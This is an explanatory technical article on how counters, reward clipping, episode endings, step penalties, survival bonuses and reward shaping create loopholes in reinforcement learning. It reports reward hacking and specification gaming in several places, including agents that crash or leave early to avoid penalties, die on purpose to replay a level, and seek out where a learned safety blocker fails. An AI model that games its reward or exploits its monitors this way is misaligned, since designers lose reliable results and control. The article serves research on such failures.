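# Reward loopholes from counters, caps and episode endings in reinforcement learning

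## Episodes, rewards and the ways a reward signal can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The reward is a number computed by other software, which can include counters that add up points, limits on the size of a reward or the length of a run, and rules for deciding when a run is over. A mistake in any of these parts can change what the program learns. For instance, a points counter that runs out of digits can turn a success into a heavy penalty. Researchers often classify such failures as "reward hacking", although some of them work quite differently.

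### Agent, environment and return

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which training adjusts. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a start state to an end.

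In a made-up example, a simulated robot must walk to a target ten metres away without falling. It sends commands to its motors ten times a second. It earns one point each time it gets a metre closer to the target than it has been before, and ten more for touching the target. The episode ends when the robot touches the target, when it falls, or after 200 steps (20 seconds).

Training pushes the policy towards a high return, the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards usually discounted:

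G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end. γ can also be read as an assumption that the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step. At ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 then gives an expected remaining time of about two seconds. That is too short for a robot that needs ten seconds to reach its target, because at the start of the walk the ten points for touching the target count for only about 0.06, compared with 3.7 when γ is 0.99.

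A robot that walks the whole way at a metre a second collects 20 points, but its discounted return is about 9.7 with γ at 0.99. The training algorithm optimizes the discounted return, while researchers usually publish the undiscounted total. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that these are different objectives and asks researchers to state the discount factor for each. A slow, safe walk may collect more points than a faster walk that sometimes ends in a fall, yet have a lower discounted return.

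### From an event to the learner

The reward pipeline is all the code between an event in the environment and the number the learning algorithm receives. Every part of this code runs on the last step of a successful walk.

The robot has covered nine metres and its counter reads 9. It then completes the tenth metre and triggers the event by touching the target, so the counter adds eleven points and reads 20. The environment subtracts the previous reading from this total and gives the change, 11, as the reward. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used interface between learning programs and Atari 2600 games, works the same way. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that the reward at each step is typically the difference in score between frames. This method is convenient because the differences add up to the final score, but one bad reading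 produces a bad reward.

Reward clipping forces every reward into a fixed range, here −1 to 1, so the 11 becomes a 1. Castro traces the practice to DQN (Deep Q-Network), the 2015 program that learned to play dozens of Atari games. Scores in those games differ widely in scale, and clipping let DQN's developers use the same learning settings for all of them. But clipping also gives the agent the same reward whether the original was 1 or 1,000. The robot now earns no more for the metre in which it touches the target than for any other metre.

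The environment then sets a flag to show that the episode is over. The learner receives the observation, the clipped reward and the flag, and updates the policy.

Now suppose the counter has only four bits, so it cannot hold a number above 15. The total of 20 wraps around to 4, which is called an overflow or rollover.

| Stage | Counter with enough room | Counter that stops at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before the last step | 9 | 9 |
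| Reading after the last step | 20 | 4 |
| Difference | +11 | −5 |
| After clipping | +1 | −1 |

The robot has done exactly what its designer wanted but receives a penalty. Clipping also hides the size of the error, since the learner would receive the same −1 for a drop of a million points.

The pipeline caps both the size of each reward, through clipping, and the number of rewards in an episode, through the 200-step limit. The ending rule controls the flag, and it is easy to overlook because it is often a library's default setting. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and software can end the episode either when the first life is lost or when the game is over. Castro found that the libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium end the episode when the game is over by default, whereas CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it at the first lost life. This setting had a large effect on performance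 in his experiments with DQN. Two laboratories using the same game can therefore train their agents on different tasks without realizing it.

Textbook descriptions of an algorithm start from a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, in which the future depends only on the current state and action. They take the reward as given and leave out most of the counters, clipping and flags in the code that connects the model to a real game or simulator.

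### Termination and truncation

An episode can end by termination or truncation, and a learner has to treat the two differently. Termination is part of the task, such as a fall or a finished game, and no reward can follow it. Truncation happens when something outside the task, usually a time or length limit, stops an episode that could have continued. In the robot example, the episode terminates when the robot falls or touches the target. If the 200-step limit is there only to save computing time, reaching it is truncation.

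Mathematically, termination means entering an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Truncation doesn't correspond to entering such a state. When the episode was cut off, the robot was still somewhere on the floor, and another step would have moved it.

Gymnasium, an open-source library that succeeded OpenAI's Gym as a standard interface for such environments, gives each kind of ending its own signal. A program calls the function `step` with an action and gets back five values: the observation, the reward, two true-or-false values named `terminated` and `truncated`, and a bundle of diagnostic information. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time. That works as a rule of thumb, but the library's reference page, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, defines truncation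 more broadly, by any condition outside the decision process, such as an agent physically going out of bounds.

A time limit can count as termination, however, if it is built into the task, according to the Farama Foundation's article *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. If the robot's job is to reach the target within 20 seconds, running out of time is a failure. The observation must then include the time remaining. Otherwise, when the robot is two metres from the target, the agent can't tell whether it has ten seconds left or half a second, although its prospects are very different in each case.

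Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as quickly as possible. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly that number of laps. It can cross the line at a speed and angle that would put the car into the wall a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its return. If the end of the last lap is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue, so it gives up some reward within the measured laps and drives more safely towards the end. The two cases have the same track, car and reward for every step, and differ only in whether the ending is flagged as a termination or a truncation.

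The flag has this effect because the agent bootstraps, meaning it uses its own estimate of future reward in place of rewards it has not yet observed. The agent should set that estimate to zero after a termination and keep it after a truncation.

Before version 0.26, Gym used a single flag, `done`, for both termination and truncation. The diagnostic bundle showed whether a time limit had caused the ending, but many programmers never looked there. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the four tutorials that Google ranked highest for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled the distinction correctly. The developers considered hiding the extra information inside the old flag so that existing programs would keep working. They rejected the idea because old code would have kept ignoring truncation without producing an error message.

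### Reward hacking and the faults that resemble it

Reward hacking means gaining high reward without achieving the result the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues call the same thing "specification gaming" in *Specification gaming* (2020), and had collected around 60 examples by then. The vocabulary has since spread to language models, where the reward often comes from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic checker. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming", "reward overoptimization" and "reward tampering" among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Reward tampering, the narrowest of these terms, means that an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by altering the memory that stores it.

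There is also a formal definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the software pays. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

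J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot earns 1 for the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner values those two clean rooms twice as much as a clean attic. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, no such reversal occurs in this example.

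Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable under this definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that calling a reward hackable does not indicate how bad the outcome will be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which a proxy tracks the true reward under some existing policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that policy achieved.

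For faults in counters, caps and ending rules it helps to ask who, if anyone, benefits.

Sometimes the agent gains reward from the fault. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Similarly, if the walking robot's counter gave reward for every metre line crossed in either direction, the robot could step back and forth over one line until time ran out. A designer who watched only the reward would see it rise and think the agent was learning the task.

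Sometimes the fault penalises good behaviour. With the four-bit counter and no clipping, a robot that stops after nine metres keeps its 9 points, while one that reaches the target ends with 4, so training will favour stopping. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports the same problem in an emulator that sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million. The inequality of Skalse and colleagues holds here too, because the worse policy earns more points, but the agent has not found a shortcut. The robot that stops gets less than half of the 20 points that a sound counter would have given for success. The agent appears unable to learn the last metre, and a designer may waste weeks on the learning algorithm instead of fixing the counter.

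Sometimes the agent behaves well but the reported score is wrong. Toromanoff and colleagues examined a published score of 2,311,815 in the game Atlantis and judged it almost certainly an error, because nobody could reach it within the usual limit of 30 minutes of play. The agent itself may have played well. Even a correct score can mislead in such a game. Agents in Atlantis never die, so a 30-minute limit yields about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Faults like these need not affect training, but they make comparisons between agents unreliable, and retraining will not fix them.

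Testing an untrained agent may not reveal any of these problems. The robot's counter, for example, works correctly until the robot can walk the full ten metres. Loopholes that reward the agent can similarly stay hidden. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses.

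## Why ending an episode changes which behaviour scores best

An agent's actions often determine how long an episode lasts, and so how many rewards and penalties it collects. If falling over ends the episode, a robot that falls stops earning points, but it also avoids any further penalties for each step. When steps are penalised, an early failure can therefore score better than a slow success, even though the counters and reward code work exactly as written.

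### A crash that outscores the goal

Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive to a target. The reward function subtracts 1 point per step to encourage speed. Reaching the target takes 20 steps and earns 10 points. The robot can also hit a wall after 2 steps and lose 5 points. Either event ends the episode.

| Behaviour | Steps | Step costs | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the target | 20 | −20 | +10 | −10 |
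| Crash into the wall | 2 | −2 | −5 | −7 |

Crashing scores 3 points more than reaching the target, so a learning algorithm that works perfectly will teach the robot to crash. The mistake is easy to miss in the reward code, which gives 15 points more for reaching the target than for hitting the wall. But driving to the target takes 18 more steps, and the robot loses 18 points over those steps.

In general, let g be the goal reward, p the crash penalty and k the cost of a step, and suppose that the goal takes m steps and the crash n. Without discounting, the goal wins if

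g − km > −p − kn, which is the same as g + p > k(m − n).

Reaching the goal scores better than crashing only if the goal reward plus the crash penalty exceeds the step cost times the difference in steps. In the example, the reward and penalty add up to 15, which is less than 18. The designer could raise the goal reward above 13, raise the crash penalty above 8, or cut the step cost below 0.83. But a fix that works for one route may fail for a longer one. If someone moves the target so that the drive takes 50 steps, the goal reward and crash penalty must total more than 48.

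The condition can also fail early in training, when the robot is still slow. With a goal reward of 20, the 20-step drive scores 0, which is better than crashing. But a robot that wanders for 60 steps before it finds the target scores −40, which is much worse than crashing. It may settle on crashing before it discovers the short route.

Discounting shrinks both the goal reward and the later step costs. The condition becomes

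γ^(m−1) g + γ^(n−1) p > k(γ^n − γ^m)/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99 and the original rewards, the drive returns about −9.9 and the crash about −6.9, so the crash still wins.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A step cost is one case of a more general change: adding the same number c to every reward. If an episode has T steps and an original return of G, its new return is

(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + … + γ^(T−1)(r_(T−1) + c) = G + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

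Without discounting, the added amount is cT. When all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true of a task that never ends, where the added amount is c/(1 − γ). When lengths differ, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. With γ at 0.99, an episode of 2 steps gains 1.99c, one of 20 steps 18.2c, and one of 200 steps 86.6c.

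Adding 1 to every reward in the driving example cancels the step penalty, so the drive returns 10 and the crash −5, as the designer intended. Adding 2 turns the penalty into a bonus of 1 per step, and the drive returns 30. But if the episode can last 200 steps, a robot that waits beside the target and touches it on the last step returns 210. Without discounting, any positive bonus makes waiting score higher than driving straight to the target. With γ at 0.99 and no time limit, waiting scores higher once the bonus exceeds about 0.10 per step, because the discounted bonuses then total more than the 10 points for reaching the target. The range of step rewards that makes the robot drive promptly to the target is therefore narrow, and its limits depend on the other rewards, the length of the route and the discount factor. Trained agents have both quit early to avoid step penalties and stayed alive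 to collect bonuses.

The constant causes particular trouble when software learns the reward from people. In a common method, people choose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the software looks for a reward function that explains their choices, usually assuming that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that if both clips have the same length, adding c to every reward changes both totals equally. The choices therefore contain no information about c, although c can determine whether the agent should reach the goal or avoid it. In the paper's example, a grid world gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, and changing −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. Without a correction, rewards learned this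 way performed very poorly in the paper's grid worlds, with both human and simulated preferences. The paper suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes one correction, which is to continue the record past the end of the episode with steps that have a reward of 0. Suppose two clips each last five steps, but in one of them the episode ends after two. The constant c can then shift two rewards in that clip and five in the other, so it no longer cancels out.

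### An ended episode is worth zero

This correction works because it makes explicit the assumption that the absorbing state after termination gives a reward of 0 forever. Adding a constant c to every reward in the code does not change that 0, because the code never sets it. Ending the episode therefore becomes less attractive relative to continuing if c is positive, and more attractive if c is negative. Adding c to every step in the absorbing state as well would raise the return of every episode by c/(1 − γ), whatever its length, and the ranking of behaviours would stay the same.

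The zero reward after an episode ends matters even when nobody writes a step cost or a bonus. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called a discriminator tries to distinguish an agent's actions from an expert's, and the agent earns reward by looking like the expert. A formula converts the discriminator's output D, a number between 0 and 1, into that reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative and so acts as a bonus for staying alive. Another, log(D), is never positive and so acts as a step cost. The formula can therefore favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did.

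Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second, and close to 0 for going back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does. With γ at 0.99, copying the expert gives a discounted return of about 0.77. An agent scores higher, about 1.06, if it goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing.

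Their remedy is to mark the absorbing state in the observation and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from the expert's demonstrations. Ending can then be worth more or less than zero, depending on whether the expert ended the episode in the same way. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for the underlying problem with two tasks that differ only in whether every step gives a reward of +1 or −1. An algorithm biased towards long or short episodes does well on one and badly on the other.

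### Ideal agents that avoid or seek death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that the sign of the rewards can have the same effect on an ideal agent. They work with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, although no computer can run it. The probabilities AIXI assigns to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward values death exactly as it would an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

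The two theorems about seeking and avoiding death concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. Both require bounded rewards and at least one available action with a non-zero value, where value means expected future reward. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0.

- If all rewards are non-negative, the action with non-zero value must be worth more than 0, so the agent avoids the deadly action.
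- If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive is worth less than 0, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. The shift leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, and it would not affect the agent's choices in the standard setting, where the interaction never stops.

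The theorem about non-negative rewards covers only certain death, so it does not guarantee that the agent will be cautious. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weight of a reward halves with each step, starting at one half. Always playing safe is then worth 1, which is better than the 2/3 from always taking the risk. If the risky action gave 4 instead, always taking it would be worth 4/3, so the agent would do better by facing a 50% chance of death at every step, even though all its rewards are positive.

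The assumption of a known environment also matters. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a risk. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true risk stays high, because only its own death could correct the estimate. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trains over many episodes and can learn from thousands of crashes, so the theorems for a known environment are probably a better guide to its behaviour than the AIXI result.

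Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The crash example shows another difficulty, which is that the way of ending an episode that loses the least reward may involve damage that the reward function barely penalises.

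Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. It could instead represent ignorance, because some hypotheses in the agent's model stop making predictions at a certain point. On this view, the agent considers every way the interaction might continue and judges each policy by the worst of them. If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, the same as death, so the two interpretations agree.

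With other rewards, the death and ignorance interpretations can disagree. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 per step. This raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, which is more than the value of playing safe. With negative rewards, the worst continuation gives the lowest possible reward forever, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek the missing probability in its predictions. The theorem about seeking death therefore depends on the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they concede that the ignorance interpretation does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

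When an episode terminates, a trained robot or game-playing program earns no further reward, so its future return is known to be zero. If the episode is truncated instead, the future return is uncertain, and the agent has to estimate what it would have earned by continuing.

### Reward shaping and the value of the last state

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a technique called reward shaping. A carelessly chosen extra reward can become a goal in itself. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

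Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to avoid this in 1999. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses some when it leaves one. Without discounting, these extra rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing by running in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the guarantee holds if the task never ends or if every episode ends in an absorbing state with a potential of zero.

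Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the last state needs this treatment. Over an episode of T steps, each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount. These terms cancel, which leaves a total shaping reward of

γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start).

The agent can't influence Φ(start), but its actions determine where and when the episode ends. If Φ(end) is not zero, it acts as an extra reward for ending in that particular state. Setting Φ(end) to zero removes this extra reward.

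In Grześ's example an agent can choose between two goals, and its current state has a potential of 0.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shaped reward, γ = 0.99 | 990 | 109.9 |
| Shaped reward with end potentials set to zero | 0 | 100 |

Goal B is the right choice, but the shaped reward favours goal A whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Discount factors used in practice are nearly always higher. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but this doesn't solve the problem because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the total.

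The same error can hide a faulty reward. In the driving example without discounting, suppose the potential is the number of metres covered, which is 10 at the target and 1 at the wall. If the programmer forgets to set the end potentials to zero, the drive returns −10 + 10 = 0 and the crash returns −7 + 1 = −6. The robot learns to drive to the target, and the reward appears to work. If a colleague later corrects the shaping code, the returns go back to −10 for the drive and −7 for the crash, and the robot starts crashing. Correct shaping can't repair a reward that ranks the crash first, since it preserves the original ranking. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that the original reward has to provide the incentive to end in a goal state.

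Müller and Kudenko also connect shaping to the constant c. Adding c to every reward has the same effect as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). For a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is 100, and the shaping reward for each ordinary step is 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. But the end state must have a potential of zero, so the shaping reward for the final step is −100. With this final penalty, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −100 whether an episode lasts 2 steps or 200, so the best policy stays the same. An ordinary step penalty omits the final −100, which is why it favours early endings.

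But including the charge can make learning harder. An untrained robot would lose 100 points on reaching either the wall or the target. Müller and Kudenko warn that large negative shaping rewards like this can steer an agent's exploration away from all endings, while large positive ones can steer it towards any ending. The guarantee applies to the best policy and doesn't ensure that the agent will find it quickly.

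When an episode ends at a time limit, the shaping code and the learning algorithm have to treat the ending consistently. Grześ says that the potential must be zero in the last state before the limit, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct when the calculation ignores everything after the cut-off. But a learner that bootstraps after truncation adds an estimate of future shaped reward, and if that estimate is accurate, it already includes the −Φ(end) needed to cancel the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract Φ(end) twice.

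The potential now often comes from a neural network, which doesn't automatically output zero at the end of an episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that programmers have to impose this condition explicitly when the potential is learned. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the same requirement for all terminal states.

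The error can also affect several agents at once. Grześ describes a game in which two players choose their moves together and can end up with 10, 9 or −10. No pair of strategies leading to −10 is stable, because one player could do better by switching strategy. A large enough potential on the −10 state makes it stable for both players to go there.

Some researchers keep non-zero end potentials on purpose. If the only reward is for reaching the goal and end potentials are zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent came close or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* therefore keeps the end potentials non-zero. This has a stronger effect on learning speed, but it no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

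## Agents that end the episode early, and agents that only stay alive

The crashing robot in the previous section was a made-up example, but researchers have seen real agents do the same thing. Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, describes an agent that a coworker was training to navigate a room. The episode ended without a penalty if the agent went out of bounds. Penalties inside the room were plentiful and positive rewards were hard to earn, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as it could. Irpan heard the story secondhand and had seen no video of it, and he gives no figures and doesn't say how the coworker fixed the problem. He found the story plausible, and it is consistent with how returns add up, since an agent that would lose reward by staying gets a higher total by leaving early.

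The agent's skill matters here as well as the rewards. Suppose that a successful attempt at the goal scores 10, a failed attempt costs 20 in collisions, and leaving at once scores 0. An agent that succeeds with probability q can expect

10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

from trying, which beats leaving only if q is above two-thirds. A beginner succeeds far less often than that, so leaving really is its best option. Once it leaves every time, it gets no more practice and q stays low.

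Irpan prefers to reserve the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns more than the solution the designer had in mind. He thinks a much more common problem is a poor local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. The agent in the room could be an example of either. If quitting scores higher than even perfect navigation, the reward is wrong and more training won't help. If perfect navigation would score higher, as in the example with made-up numbers, the designer can keep the reward and make the early stages of training easier, for instance by starting some episodes close to the goal.

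A penalty for leaving also works, but in this example it has to exceed 20 points to deter an agent that never succeeds. The designer can also flag the exit as a truncation, which Gymnasium's definition allows when an agent goes out of bounds. A learner that bootstraps then adds its estimate of the rewards still to come. For a clumsy agent that estimate is negative, so the agent no longer avoids the expected losses by leaving. The estimate may be poor because the agent never gathers experience beyond the boundary to correct it.

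### Dying to replay a level

An agent can also gain reward by dying if the episode continues afterwards. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. The player has three lives and scores points by eating seeds and destroying the coyote, among other things (Farama Foundation, *Road Runner*). *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that learning agents are known to find in this game. The agent dies at a particular moment on Level 1, and the game makes it repeat part of the level. It earns more points there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

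Suppose the repeated stretch is worth 1,000 points and a beginner earns 200 points with each life it uses on Level 2. If it goes straight on with all three lives, it scores 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600. If it dies twice at the end of the stretch and goes on with its last life, it scores 3 × 1,000 + 200 = 3,200. Going straight on scores more only when a life on Level 2 is worth more than 1,000 points. But an agent that uses two lives on replays gets only a third of the practice on Level 2, so it may never become that good. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum where a human player would never get stuck.

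Researchers studying how to train agents without accidents tried to stop the deaths on Level 1. One approach was to give the agent a very large penalty for dying. In Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best score the agent could achieve by 15,000 points, so no number of replays could make up for a death. The agent died much less often than one without the penalty, but its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero. At unpredictable times it became stuck in a policy of dying quickly and lost many points.

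An experiment with the game Pong suggests why a penalty may not be enough. Saunders and colleagues penalised an agent for trying to enter a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. Even after mastering the game, the agent still tried about once every hundred episodes. It stopped completely only when they both switched off learning and made it always choose its preferred action. The second change alone did not help. They concluded that the network was forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger for long enough sees few new examples of it, and further training on other situations can overwrite what it had learned. The agent may then try the forbidden behaviour again, even though the penalty correctly ranks it as worse.

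The main approach was to block fatal actions before they reached the game. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and replaced any action that was about to cause a death. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. In Road Runner, the first version of the network worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then found a part of the screen where the network failed to recognise the danger, and waited there for the coyote to kill it. Deaths rose to 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the network's training data and retrained it, which cut the rate to 0.0001.

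The first version failed because the agent could still earn points by dying and replaying part of the game. It therefore benefited from finding any situation the network misjudged, and it had millions of frames in which to find one. Giving no reward for the replayed stretch would have removed this incentive.

### Survival bonuses and standing still

Designers of simulated walkers often discourage early endings with a survival bonus, a reward for each step that the episode continues. In Humanoid-v1, a task from OpenAI Gym, a simulated human body has to learn to move forward. The bonus is 5 points per step, and the episode ends when the body falls or after 1,000 steps. A humanoid that stands still for the whole episode therefore collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

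Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that their method produced this behaviour in the Gym walkers. The method changes the policy's weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, runs an episode with each version, and moves the weights towards the version that scored higher. Suppose the current policy stands still, and a small change makes the humanoid step forward and topple after 100 steps. The new version scores little more than 500 points, compared with about 5,000 for standing, so the method moves away from stepping, even though a policy usually has to stumble before it can walk.

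To fix this, Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the reward during training. They kept it when they tested the finished policies, so that their scores could be compared with other people's. With this change the method learned to move the humanoid forward, although in some runs it hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

The bonus had also distorted comparisons between algorithms. Researchers often count how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score, and earlier papers had used 2,500 or 5,280 for Humanoid-v1. A humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing for half an episode, and 5,280 is only 280 points more than it gets by standing for a full one, or about 0.3 points per step. Mania and colleagues thought neither threshold was a meaningful test of locomotion and used 6,000 instead, which requires an average of at least 1 point per step on top of the bonus over 1,000 steps.

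In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker in PyBullet, another physics simulator, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, then tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait and fell forward. With a bonus of 5, it kept its balance but never took a step.

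Removing the bonus helped Mania and colleagues but hurt Reda and colleagues. A possible reason, suggested by Mania and colleagues, is that the designers of the Gym tasks probably added the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. Such a policy keeps moving, so it can't easily settle into standing still. TD3, the algorithm Reda and colleagues used, adds random noise to the agent's actions during training, which fits this explanation. But the two studies also used different simulators and bodies, and neither tested the explanation. Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms may respond differently to the bonus.

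The best bonus also depends on how reliably the agent can walk. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step in addition to the bonus b, but the walker has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. It then completes about 632 of the 1,000 steps on average and earns about 632(b + 1) points, while standing still earns 1,000b.

| Bonus per step | Walking, with a 0.1% risk of falling | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
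| 0 | 632 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,265 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3,794 | 5,000 |

In this example, standing still earns more than imperfect walking whenever the bonus exceeds about 1.7 points. An expert walker that never fell would earn more than a standing one at any bonus, so with a bonus of 5 the designer's reward is still highest for perfect walking. But to get there, the learner has to go through a long stretch of imperfect walking that earns less than standing still.

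The way an agent controls its motors can make it even more likely to settle on standing still. In most of these tasks the policy sets the torque at each joint, and keeping balance takes constant adjustment. If the policy instead sets target angles and a low-level controller moves the joints towards them, one fixed set of angles may be enough to hold a standing pose. Reda and colleagues found that agents controlled this way were more likely to get stuck, especially the two-legged walker. To fix this without changing the reward, they first trained the walker from a wider range of starting poses, then returned to the usual one once it had mastered a basic gait.

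Designers could avoid the need for a bonus by letting the episode continue after a fall, but the agent may then learn to move without getting up. Episodes of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, end only when time runs out. Irpan describes a HalfCheetah agent that learned to move forward while lying on its back. He guesses the agent first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then learned to turn the fall into a backflip, and finally found it easier to push itself along upside down than to get up and run. Ending the episode at the first fall would have prevented this behaviour.

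### Why legged_gym sets negative totals to zero

Developers of controllers for real robots often add penalties for movements that would waste energy or damage the machine. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia released legged_gym, a widely used open-source program for training two- and four-legged robots in simulation. At each step, it adds up rewards for moving at the commanded speed and penalties for high motor torques, sudden changes of action, collisions and other faults. By default, if the total is negative, the program sets it to zero. According to a comment in the code, this is to avoid problems with early termination.

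Early in training, a robot flails, and the penalties can outweigh the rewards. Suppose it earns 0.3 points per step for its speed and loses 0.5 in penalties. Staying up for 1,000 steps then scores −200, while falling after 20 steps scores −4, so the robot would learn to fall. If each step's total cannot go below zero, both score 0. Falling then has no advantage, and staying up becomes the better choice once some steps have a positive total.

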